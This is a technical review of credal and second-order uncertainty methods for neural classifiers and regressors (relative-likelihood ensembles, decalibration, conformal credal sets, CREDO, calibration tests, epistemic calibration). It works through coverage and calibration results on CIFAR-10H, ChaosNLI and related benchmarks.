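Nobody knows the true class probabilities of an input such as a photograph, so researchers collect labels from many people and treat the vote shares as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H provides about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each pair of sentences in ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

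These vote shares are noisy. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.5 and a network correctly gives the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. The observed share still falls outside that interval 27% of the time with 100 votes, and about 40% of the time with 51 votes. The test therefore understates the coverage of narrow sets, and the error is largest for the best predictors.

Rare classes cause a further problem. If 2% of people would call an image a truck, a sample of 51 votes will contain none for truck 36% of the time. A softmax network gives every class a probability above zero, so a box drawn around softmax outputs never contains a share of exactly zero. Nearly every CIFAR-10H image has at least one class with no votes, so an exact check would count all of those images as uncovered. The published coverage figures must therefore depend on rounding somewhere in the calculation.

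The votes may also differ from the label distribution the network learned. CIFAR-10H covers only test images, so the networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, one per image. A network that learned the original labelling process perfectly could still miss the vote shares of a different crowd. Statistical tests of set calibration avoid these problems by using ordinary labels, but they don't check each input's set separately.

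### Keeping every plausible model

Löhr and colleagues define the set through relative likelihood. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the probability it gives to all the training labels together. The method keeps every model whose likelihood is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one:

$$\mathcal C_\alpha = \Bigl\{h : \frac{L(h)}{L(h_{\text{best}})} \ge \alpha\Bigr\}.$$

The credal set for an input then comes from the predictions of all these models. The paper's example is ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which come up heads. The best estimate of the bias is 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so $\alpha=0.9$ excludes it and $\alpha=0.8$ includes it. The interval for $\alpha=0.9$ runs from 0.53 to 0.67, but with 600 heads in 1,000 tosses it would run from 0.593 to 0.607. The set shrinks as data accumulate, which the usual evidential losses do not achieve.

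A neural network has too many possible weight settings to list, so the researchers approximate the set with an ensemble. They train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best model. They then train each further member until its likelihood reaches a chosen fraction of the best model's. With five members and $\alpha=0.8$, for example, the fractions are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the fifth member is the best model itself. To predict, they draw a box around the members' predictions, as the credal wrapper and CreDRO do.

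Early stopping alone gives too little variety, because networks normally start with nearly equal probabilities for all classes and move in similar directions. Before training, Löhr and colleagues therefore add 100 to the last-layer bias of one class in each member. One member starts by giving "cat" a probability near 1 for every image, another does the same for "dog", and so on. The box initially contains almost every probability vector and shrinks as the members train. Coverage was lower with a smaller bias, and some members failed to reach their target likelihood with a bias of 500.

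The experiments seem to have applied $\alpha$ differently from the formula. At $\alpha=0.2$, one CIFAR-10 member classified only 49% of test images correctly. Under the formula, this $\alpha$ allows a total drop in log-likelihood of 1.6 across all 50,000 training images. Lowering the right class's probability from nearly 1 to 0.2 on a single image would cause that much of a drop, so a network that is wrong on half the test images should far exceed it. The reported accuracies make sense if $\alpha$ limits the average likelihood per image.

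But then the set no longer shrinks as data is added, because the total allowance grows in proportion to the number of examples. In the coin example, a limit of 0.9 per toss gives an interval from 0.37 to 0.80 whenever 60% of the tosses are heads, however many tosses there are.

### Coverage in practice

The table shows the results for coverage and OOD detection. All ensembles have 20 members, and the last column gives the AUROC for using the entropy difference to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers.

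| Method | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width | SVHN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.851 | 0.688 | 0.754 | 0.234 | 0.582 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.634 | 0.138 | 0.862 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.410 | 0.369 | 0.581 | 0.106 | 0.906 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha=1$ | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.498 | 0.050 | 0.948 |
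| Credal wrapper | 0.453 | 0.393 | 0.450 | 0.037 | 0.957 |
| Convex hull of ordinary ensemble | 0.298 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.955 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.195 | 0.352 | 0.331 | 0.129 | 0.907 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0.943 |

The relative-likelihood method is the only one in the table that reaches high coverage on both datasets. On ChaosNLI, however, its coverage is only slightly above its average width for most values of $\alpha$, so it barely beats the program that ignores its input. The wrapper does about as well at its one setting. The credal Bayesian networks do worse than that program, but this may be due to the implementation. Löhr and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own version. In a later comparison, its single networks classified about 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had an ECE of about 0.64, so they were severely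 underconfident.

On CIFAR-10, most methods have coverage well above their average width. The hull has zero coverage partly because its volume is smaller, and probably also because some classes receive no votes.

The value of $\alpha$ that gives high coverage works poorly for OOD detection. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 adds barely trained members that disagree about both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the AUROC falls to 0.582. OOD detection works best at $\alpha=1$, where every member should match the best model's likelihood. The method is then close to an ordinary ensemble with unusual starting weights. The experiments in *probly* use $\alpha=1$ because of these results, so they test the version with the least coverage.

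A third dataset, QualityMRI, has only 310 images in two classes. Many of the networks were about 50% accurate on it, below the 62% they would have reached by always choosing the more common class, so its coverage figures are of little use for judging the methods.

### Decalibration

Training 20 networks is impractical for very large models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, start from one trained network and ask how far they can distort its probabilities before the training data rule the result out. For each class $k$, they add a constant $t$ to that class's logit on every input. If the softmax output was $p_k(x)$, it becomes

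$$p_k(x;t)=\frac{p_k(x)\,e^{t}}{1-p_k(x)+p_k(x)\,e^{t}}.$$

The method allows every $t$ for which the training likelihood stays at or above a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value. The log-likelihood is a concave function of $t$, so the allowed values form an interval from $t_k^-$ to $t_k^+$. Since $p_k(x;t)$ rises with $t$, the two ends give the lower and upper probability of class $k$. The developer only has to find these two constants for each class and can then use them for every new input.

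Suppose a two-class network predicts 0.5 for all $N$ training examples, and half of the labels are positive. Shifting the logit changes every prediction to the same $p$, so the likelihood condition becomes

$$\frac N2\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)\ge\log\alpha, \qquad\text{with ends}\qquad p=\tfrac12\Bigl(1\pm\sqrt{1-\alpha^{2/N}}\Bigr).$$

For $\alpha=0.15$, close to the level of a classical 95% confidence interval, 100 examples give an interval from 0.40 to 0.60, and 10,000 examples give one from 0.490 to 0.510. The interval is ten times narrower with a hundred times more data, as it should be.

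The width also depends on how tightly the network fits its training data. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.999 on each of 10,000 balanced training examples, small shifts in the logit reduce the likelihood only slightly. The same $\alpha$ then allows shifts of about 0.61 in either direction, and a new input with a softmax output of 0.5 gets an interval from 0.35 to 0.65.

### Same output, same interval

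The constants $t_k^-$ and $t_k^+$ are the same for every input. Substituting them into the formula for $p_k(x;t)$ gives bounds that depend on the input only through $p_k(x)$. Two inputs with the same softmax output therefore always get the same credal set.

This seriously limits decalibration as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it can reflect how much data the network had overall but not how much it had near a particular input. A photograph that people label cat half the time and dog half the time, with thousands of similar training images, gets the same interval as a meaningless image that happens to produce the same output, even though the network has far more evidence about the first. Shifting all the logits together would not help, because those shifts would also be the same for every input.

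The intervals are also narrow wherever the network is confident. Shifting the logit by about 0.39 in either direction, as in the case with 100 examples, turns an output of 0.5 into an interval from 0.40 to 0.60, but an output of 0.99 into an interval from 0.985 to 0.993.

Even so, decalibration did well on coverage. On CIFAR-10 it gave a better trade-off than the wrapper, the credal deep ensemble and the Bayesian networks, and it beat relative-likelihood ensembles where coverage was high. On ChaosNLI it performed about as well as the best existing methods but could reach both low and high coverage. A method that cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance can therefore do well on this test, because coverage is averaged over familiar inputs, regardless of which ones get wide sets.

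Decalibration was also weak at OOD detection. At its best setting, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.894, while a wrapped ensemble of 20 networks reached 0.957. It trailed the ensemble by 2 to 5 points on the other four OOD datasets. A single network retrained with an evidential loss reached 0.938 on SVHN. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which estimates how densely the training images fill the region around an input's features, reached 0.973 on SVHN but did worse than decalibration on Fashion-MNIST.

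The single network takes much less computation. It trained in about 36 minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the wrapper's ten networks and three and a half hours for the ten relative-likelihood members. Prediction was also more than seven times faster.

### Sets for models that developers cannot retrain

Because decalibration needs only logits and some labelled examples, Hofman and colleagues could apply it to models that are impractical to retrain. One is TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data that reads the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts new rows without changing its weights. To obtain known probabilities, they trained a random forest on each table and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from these probabilities, gave them to TabPFN, and checked whether its sets contained the forest's probabilities. The sets were small and often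 contained them. This test avoids the noise of human votes, but it measures only how well TabPFN recovers the smooth or simple patterns that a shallow forest can produce.

They also used the sets to choose which rows to label next. TabPFN became more accurate when it was given labels for the rows it was most uncertain about than for randomly chosen rows. A fairer baseline would be rows chosen by ordinary softmax uncertainty, since the sets contain no other information about a row.

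CLIP matches images to written descriptions, so it can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. Its original training data were unavailable, so the researchers used the CIFAR-10 training images to set the likelihood limit. The resulting credal sets had high coverage and small widths on CIFAR-10H. CLIP misclassified a ship in a dry dock, but its intervals for ship, truck and automobile were wide. The results were less reassuring for a melanoma image, which BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images, misclassified with high confidence and narrow intervals. The general CLIP classified it correctly, with wider intervals.

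### Training on disagreement between annotators

The votes of several annotators can also serve as training data. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) turns them into a credal label, which is a set of acceptable probability vectors. The set contains every vector that gives the leading class at least its share of the votes, however the remaining probability is divided. If 70 of 100 people say cat, 20 say dog and 10 say fox, the label contains every vector that gives cat at least 0.7.

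The network has two output layers on top of shared features, and each training label is a set of probability vectors. The optimistic layer trains on the vector in the set that gives it the lowest loss, and the pessimistic layer trains on the one that gives it the highest. The prediction is the line segment between the two outputs, and users who need a single vector can take its midpoint. The distance between the outputs is the uncertainty score. Wang and Chau report a favourable balance of accuracy, calibration and selective prediction in experiments with human votes, predictions of other networks and artificially softened labels.

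They also bound the error of the midpoint prediction, but the bound assumes that each credal label contains the true probabilities. They do not prove this coverage, and the predicted sets may lack it even when the labels have it. In the cat example, a network flexible enough to minimize both losses would output $(1,0,0)$ from the optimistic layer and $(0.7,0.15,0.15)$ from the pessimistic one. The vote shares $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ are in the label but not on the segment between these outputs.

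The width of the segment is 0.3, the share of votes that did not go to cat. Ten annotators who split 7, 2 and 1 produce the same label as ten thousand who split in the same proportions. The score therefore measures how much annotators disagree, and collecting more votes would not reduce that disagreement.

### Conformal credal sets

None of the methods so far guarantees coverage. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, obtain a guarantee by setting the size of the sets on held-out inputs with known class probabilities. They train a network $g$ on part of the data and measure its error on each calibration input, for example by the total variation distance:

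$$s_i=\tfrac12\sum_k\bigl|p^*_k(x_i)-g_k(x_i)\bigr|.$$

With 500 calibration inputs and a target coverage of 90%, the radius $r$ is the 451st smallest error. The credal set for a new input contains every vector within distance $r$ of the network's prediction. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than $r$ is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds for any network, however badly trained, but a poor network gets a large radius.

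The guarantee is an average over inputs and calibration samples. If 90% of sentence pairs are clear and 10% are ambiguous, a method that always covers the clear pairs and never covers the ambiguous ones still meets a 90% coverage guarantee. With total variation distance, the credal set's radius is also the same for every input, so it cannot indicate which inputs have the most epistemic uncertainty.

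Another error measure lets the size of the credal set vary. The network outputs a Dirichlet, and the set contains the probability vectors whose density is high enough relative to the peak density. The training data are probability vectors instead of single labels, so the network can learn the spread of the Dirichlet from them, and the impossibility result for single labels does not apply.

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs over ten random splits, and average coverage met or exceeded the target. But they computed the calibration errors from vote shares, so strictly the guarantee covers a new pair's vote shares, not its true probabilities. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that a larger radius can extend the guarantee to the true probabilities if the noise in the vote shares is bounded. For a pair with two equally likely answers, the shares from 100 votes are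 within 0.12 of the true probabilities about 98% of the time. If no pair is noisier than that, a developer who wants 90% coverage of the true probabilities can aim for about 92% coverage of the vote shares and add 0.12 to the radius.

In simulations with known probabilities, the sets usually covered the truth even when each input had only one label, but they needed a large radius to do so. If a network correctly predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, each single toss is 0.5 away from the prediction. The radius is then 0.5, and the set contains every possible bias. The method also has no formula for the shape of its sets, so it has to approximate them numerically, which limits it to a few classes.

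*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true probability vector, and constructs sets of labels from such a credal set. If a group of labels has at least 90% probability under every vector in a valid credal set, it also has at least 90% probability under the true one.

### CREDO for regression

In regression, each input usually has only one observed outcome, so nobody can check whether a set contains the true distribution. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, guarantee coverage of the outcome instead. They draw many versions of a Bayesian network from its approximate posterior, and each version gives its own 90% interval for the outcome. After trimming the most extreme ends, they take the lowest lower end $\ell(x)$ and the highest upper end $u(x)$. They then measure how far outcomes in a calibration set fall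 outside these limits and add a single margin $\hat\tau$ on both sides:

$$C(x)=[\ell(x)-\hat\tau,\ u(x)+\hat\tau].$$

The length of the final interval splits into three parts. Suppose three versions give the intervals 2 to 8, 3 to 9 and 1 to 9, nothing is trimmed, and the margin is 0.5. The average length of 6.67 counts as aleatoric, the extra 1.33 needed to include all three intervals counts as epistemic, and the margins add 1. The final interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5. (If the original limits are too wide, the margin can be negative.)

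An adaptive version trims less when the nearest training examples are far away. So, unlike decalibration, it can give different widths to two inputs with similar predictions.

On 12 datasets with 30 random splits each, both versions of CREDO reached the 90% coverage target. The adaptive version had the best interval score, or statistically tied for the best, on nine datasets. On most datasets, its intervals also widened more for unusual inputs than its competitors' did. On house prices, they were 64% longer for outliers than for ordinary inputs, compared with 36% for conformalized quantile regression, a standard method without the credal step. On the concrete data, the standard method's intervals were 17% shorter for outliers, while CREDO's were 15% longer. On a few other datasets, CREDO's intervals widened less than its competitors'.

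The coverage figures do not confirm the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the margin restores coverage even if the posterior is badly wrong. Cabezas and colleagues point out that the original limits do not have this coverage guarantee. Their evidence for the split is that outliers tended to have a larger epistemic share, most clearly on six of the 12 datasets.

### Distribution shift

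Both conformal methods require new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning their order carries no information about them. A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks this condition. Errors on the new inputs can then be systematically larger, while the radius or margin stays the same.

Suppose a network's calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A radius of 0.18 covers 90% of familiar inputs. If the errors at a new hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the same radius covers only 45%. The calibration data do not show this drop, and collecting more from the old hospital would not help.

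CREDO's intervals may still widen at the new hospital if its patients are far from the training data, but nothing ensures that they widen enough. A developer can restore the average guarantee by calibrating on cases from the new hospital. This calibration requires only the outcome of each case for CREDO, but many expert opinions on each case for conformal credal sets.

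## Testing the calibration of second-order predictions

Checking coverage directly requires many labels for each input, but most test sets have only one. Single labels can still show whether some prediction inside a credal set is calibrated, and whether inputs with similar second-order predictions have the outcome frequencies that the model's mean implies. These weaker checks can detect some errors in a model's uncertainty, but a model that greatly overstates its uncertainty can still pass them.

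### One mixture for every input

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, start from an ensemble whose members predict $p_1(x),\dots,p_M(x)$. Its credal set contains every weighted average of these predictions. They call the set calibrated if some fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the same for every input, make this mixture calibrated:

$$p_w(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,p_m(x).$$

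Since chance gives even a calibrated mixture a measured error above zero, the test compares the set's error with what chance alone would produce:

1. Draw random weights and treat the resulting mixture as the truth.
2. Draw new labels from this mixture for a random sample of the images, and compute the mixture's calibration error on them.
3. Repeat this many times and take a high percentile of the errors, such as the 95th, as the threshold.
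4. Search for the weights with the lowest calibration error on the real labels, and reject the set if that error is above the threshold.

The procedure is lenient because step 4 picks the mixture that best fits the labels, while step 2 involves no search. In simulations with ECE as the error, Mortier and colleagues found that the test usually rejected calibrated sets less often than the chosen rate. Larger sets usually made the test even more lenient.

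They then tested ten combinations of dataset and architecture, with datasets ranging from CIFAR-10 to a protein dataset with 3,485 classes. Each ensemble had ten members, or ten passes for dropout. The table counts rejections for two kinds of calibration. Confidence calibration, like ordinary ECE, concerns only the top probability, while classwise calibration requires the predicted probabilities for each class to match that class's frequencies.

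| Predictor | Rejected for confidence calibration | Rejected for classwise calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The paper concludes that ensembles of deep networks are often not well calibrated. For deep ensembles, this is true of classwise calibration, but only one of the ten failed on confidence calibration. The comparison with single networks is also uneven, because an ensemble has infinitely many candidates instead of one.

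A set can pass even when the prediction people would use is poor. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a small image network, the deep ensemble passed the confidence test. Its plain average had an accuracy of 83.3% and an ECE of 0.168, which is too high to come from overconfidence alone. The weights found by the search reduced ECE to 0.015 but also reduced accuracy to 76.4%, below the 78.0% of a single network. The dropout network with rate 0.6 also passed, though it classified only 30% of the images correctly.

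### Weights that vary with the input

Fixed weights cannot express that one network is better on daytime photographs and another at night. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, therefore let the weights depend on the input. Their null hypothesis is that some weight function $w(x)$ makes the mixture calibrated for the full probability vector:

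$$P\bigl(Y=k \mid p_w(X)=s\bigr)=s_k \quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } s.$$

If the credal set contains the true probabilities for every input, some weight function reproduces them exactly, and the true probabilities are calibrated. A set with no calibrated mixture must therefore exclude the true probabilities for some inputs. However, a set that has a calibrated mixture can still exclude them. Suppose half of all photographs are taken by day, when 90% show a cat, and half at night, when 50% do. The table lists four pairs of networks and the probabilities they assign to cat.

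| Network A, day and night | Network B, day and night | Calibrated fixed mixture? | Calibrated varying mixture? | Does the set contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.5 | no | yes | always |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.8 | yes | yes | never |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | yes | yes | never |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | yes | yes | always |

In the top row, using network A by day and network B at night gives the true probabilities, which no fixed mixture can do. In the next two rows, a constant prediction of 0.7 is calibrated because 70% of the photographs show a cat. But it is wrong by 0.2 on every photograph, and the set never contains the true probability.

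The networks in the bottom row ignore the photograph. One always gives a cat probability 0 and the other always gives it probability 1, so mixing them can produce any probability. Some mixture of the two is therefore calibrated whatever the data are, and Jürgens and colleagues use a similar pair to show that many different mixtures can be calibrated. Because a set can pass the test without being informative, its width has to be reported too, as in the coverage experiments. Wide sets may partly explain the high pass rate of dropout at rate 0.6, since Mortier and colleagues suggest that heavier dropout gives larger sets.

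### Learning the weights and testing the result

To find the weight function, Jürgens and colleagues train a small network that reads the input and outputs one weight per ensemble member. Its loss is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(p_w(X),Y)\bigr]+0.01\,\widehat{\text{CE}}(p_w),$$

where $\ell$ is the Brier score or the log loss and $\widehat{\text{CE}}$ is an estimate of the calibration error. The proper scoring rule is needed because calibration alone would not favour the top row's accurate mixture over a constant 0.7, which the same two networks can also produce.

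Sorting full probability vectors into bins doesn't work well with many classes, and a binned error has no useful gradient for training. The estimate uses a kernel instead, a function that gives more weight to images whose predictions are more alike. For each image $x_j$, it computes the label frequencies $\hat r(x_j)$ among images with similar predictions and compares them with the prediction:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}}_2=\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl\|\hat r(x_j)-p_w(x_j)\bigr\|^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

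Another version replaces the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training, the researchers apply the learned weights to separate test data, repeatedly draw labels from the mixture, and reject the set if the real labels give a higher error than 95% of the simulated ones.

In simulations with 400 test examples, the new test rejected good sets at close to the chosen rate, and sometimes slightly above it because the learned weights did not transfer perfectly to new data. The 2022 test rejected good sets much less often than the chosen rate, and testing only the plain average rejected them far too often. With two classes, the new test almost always detected that the truth lay outside the set, even when the truth was very close to it. With five classes, it also had more power than the 2022 test, except with the kernel calibration error estimator, which was unreliable.

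Jürgens and colleagues also offer a proof that the rate of false rejections approaches the chosen level as the data grow. The proof assumes that the mixture with the lowest loss is calibrated whenever any mixture is. This holds if the set contains the true probabilities, as it did in the simulations of good sets, but not for the networks that give 0.6 and 0.8. Their lowest-loss mixture predicts 0.8 by day and 0.6 at night, which is closer to the truth than 0.7 but not calibrated. With enough data, the test would reject this set although a calibrated mixture exists. The false rejection is arguably useful, since the set never contains the truth, but the test would still pass two networks that both give 0.7.

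### Verdicts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Jürgens and colleagues applied the test to deep ensembles and to dropout at two rates, using two architectures for each. The table shows the number of rejections at the 5% level.

| Sets tested | Squared-distance error | Kullback–Leibler error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep ensembles | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensembles | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
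| CIFAR-100, dropout | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

On CIFAR-100, the verdict depends mostly on the error measure. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler version is more favourable because the networks were trained on log loss, which matches it. The p-values suggest underconfidence as another possible explanation. For all three sets built from ResNet-18, the real labels gave a smaller Kullback–Leibler error than any simulated labels did. That would be unusual for a calibrated mixture, because the real labels should look like typical simulated ones. An underconfident mixture could produce this result, since labels drawn from it are noisier than the real ones, and a test that rejects only large errors would not detect the underconfidence.

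The learned mixture, with its flexible weights, also received the same verdict as the plain average in all 24 comparisons, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. For these ensembles, the researchers learned little more from testing the set than they would have from testing the calibration of the average.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a criterion that uses the whole second-order distribution. Take a task with two classes and group together all inputs that receive the same distribution $\Psi$ over the probability of the positive class. The model is epistemically calibrated if the frequency of positives in every such group equals the mean of $\Psi$:

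$$P\bigl(Y=1\mid \Pi(X)=\Psi\bigr)=\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Psi}[\phi],$$

where $\Pi(X)$ is the distribution that the model returns for input $X$.

Epistemic calibration is stricter than calibration of the mean. Suppose two ensemble members both predict 0.7 on half the inputs, and predict 0.6 and 0.8 on the other half, so their mean is always 0.7. If 80% of the inputs where they agree are positive and 60% of the others are, then 70% are positive overall and the mean has zero ECE. But the model is not epistemically calibrated, because the positive rate in each group differs from the mean prediction by 0.1.

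Hoarau derives what he calls an impossibility theorem from the definition. In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. This is because every group's frequency equals its mean, so two groups with the same mean, such as the well-tested coin and the untossed coin, have the same frequency even if their spreads differ.

If a two-class model is epistemically calibrated, its mean already gives the probability that each answer is wrong, so no score based on the spread can improve selective prediction. If such a score finds errors better than the top probability of the mean does, that is evidence that the model is not epistemically calibrated. The score might still be useful to a developer, but it would work by correcting the mean.

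### What the error measure responds to

Hoarau restates the criterion so that the variance appears in it. If $r$ is the observed frequency in a group and $\Delta$ is the mean of $\Psi$, then

$$\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Psi}\bigl[(r-\phi)^2\bigr]=(r-\Delta)^2+\text{Var}(\Psi).$$

The expected squared error of the members therefore equals their variance exactly when the mean is right. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average absolute gap between squared error and variance across bins, weighted by bin size. Inputs are grouped into bins by the predictions of all members together. For a single bin with two members, the formula gives these values.

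| Members' predictions | Observed frequency | Expected squared error | Variance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

When the members' mean is 0.7 and the frequency is 0.9, the gap is the squared error of the mean, $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$, however far apart the members are. When the frequency is 0.7, members at 0.4 and 1.0 do as well as members at 0.6 and 0.8, even though their variance is nine times as large. The criterion tests the mean within groups of similar predictions. It does not penalize a needlessly wide spread, although Hoarau presents it as a check on whether the stated epistemic uncertainty can be trusted.

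The same holds for evidential networks. Like ECE, the criterion gives the same result if every Dirichlet parameter is multiplied by ten, so it would not detect a spread that comes from the penalty weight.

Coarse bins can make EECE misleading. Suppose two members predict 0.5 and 0.9 on half the inputs in a bin, and 0.9 and 0.5 on the other half. Each member averages 0.7 over the bin, and the variance on each input is 0.04. If the frequency is 0.9, the squared error computed from the averages is also 0.04, so the gap between error and variance is zero even though the mean is wrong by 0.2. If the frequency is 0.7, the mean is right but the gap is 0.04. EECE approaches the intended quantity as the bins become narrower and the data grow, but the number of bins needed can rise exponentially with the number of members.

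### Two-class results on CIFAR-10

Hoarau's definition and experiments cover only two classes, so he split CIFAR-10 into ten tasks, such as "truck or not". All methods used features from the same autoencoder, a network that compresses images, and he computed EECE with 100 bins. The table shows his results averaged over the ten tasks. DropConnect resembles dropout but switches off random connections instead of units. The centroid method measures the distance to the centre of each class. Hoarau included it only as an illustration, because its uncertainty isn't meant to be a variance.

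| Method | ECE | EECE |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian network | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Centroid distance | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The neural networks' scores are too close to rank at this precision. Because EECE squares the error of the mean, a mean that is always off by 0.1 gives an EECE of only 0.01. Bayesian logistic regression has an EECE of 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks. Hoarau attributes its poor average to the limits of a linear model on complex images, but a single failed run would explain the figures at least as well.

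The centroid method's result suggests that the bins were too coarse. With narrow bins, EECE is an average of squared errors, which can't be lower than the square of the average error. An ECE of 0.37 therefore implies an EECE of at least about 0.13, but the measured value is 0.07. Differences within bins must have cancelled part of the error. Such differences could also have raised the random forest's EECE, if its trees disagree in different ways on inputs that share a bin.

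As with ordinary ECE, a useless classifier can score zero. One image in ten is positive in each task, so a classifier whose members all give 0.1 for every image would do so. The experiments included no evidential or credal networks, so they don't show how well either type meets the criterion, even though Hoarau's framework is meant to cover both.

### Mistakes that all members share

Disagreement between models can also be too small, because they may all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, revised in 2026, argue that this makes current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They start from the classical decomposition of squared error. If $f(x)$ is the true average outcome at input $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction of a network trained on a random dataset from a random start, the expected squared error on a new outcome is

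$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl(\hat f(x)\bigr)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

More data or a better model could reduce the bias, so it is part of epistemic uncertainty. Most methods estimate only the variance, and often only part of it. For example, the members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects their random initializations but not how the predictions would change with another dataset.

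Bias also gets counted as noise. A network that learns a variance from its errors fits both systematic error and randomness with the same variance, which tends towards $\sigma^2(x)+(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2$. Suppose the true average is 5, the noise variance is 0.25, and every member of an ensemble predicts 4. Each member learns a variance of 1.25, and their disagreement is zero. The whole error is therefore classed as randomness that more data could not remove.

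Jiménez and colleagues showed this on a synthetic curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, overestimated the noise and had low epistemic uncertainty. To measure the full variance, they trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets, a procedure similar to the one used to build the reference distribution for evidential networks. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

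| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference networks | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.013 | 0.168 |
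| Bayesian network, Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

With 100 points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was about a sixth of the reference. Its squared bias, about 0.022, was three times its epistemic variance. Evidential regression had the largest bias, and its epistemic variance rose when the data increased from 100 to 500 points. Its variance at 500 points matched the reference, but this is probably a coincidence because the reference showed the opposite trend.

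Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. In this experiment, that advice fits ensembles and dropout but not the Laplace approximation, whose estimate with 100 points was about a hundred times the reference variance. It also would not fit an evidential network whose penalty weight makes the spread too wide.

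The argument applies to every method here that bases the width of its prediction intervals on disagreement among ensemble members, including the credal wrapper, CreDRO, relative-likelihood ensembles and CDEC. If all members have learned to treat a scanner's colour cast as a sign of a tumour, they may give a healthy sample tumour probabilities between 0.94 and 0.97. The resulting interval is narrow and far from the truth. Adding members with the same flaw will not widen it much, and neither will a better formula for measuring disagreement. CreDRO's varied training and the random subsets in Bootstrap Distillation can capture more of the variance, but they miss any mistake that persists across all the variations.

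Errors on held-out data do include bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend using such data to assess bias separately, and methods that fit their widths to held-out outcomes, such as JUCAL and CREDO, can partly compensate for it, but only on average. In the photograph example, two networks that both give 0.7 have a bias of 0.2 on every image, but their EECE is zero because the day and night errors cancel. Separating day and night photographs in the held-out data would reveal the bias, but the developer has to know which difference to look for.
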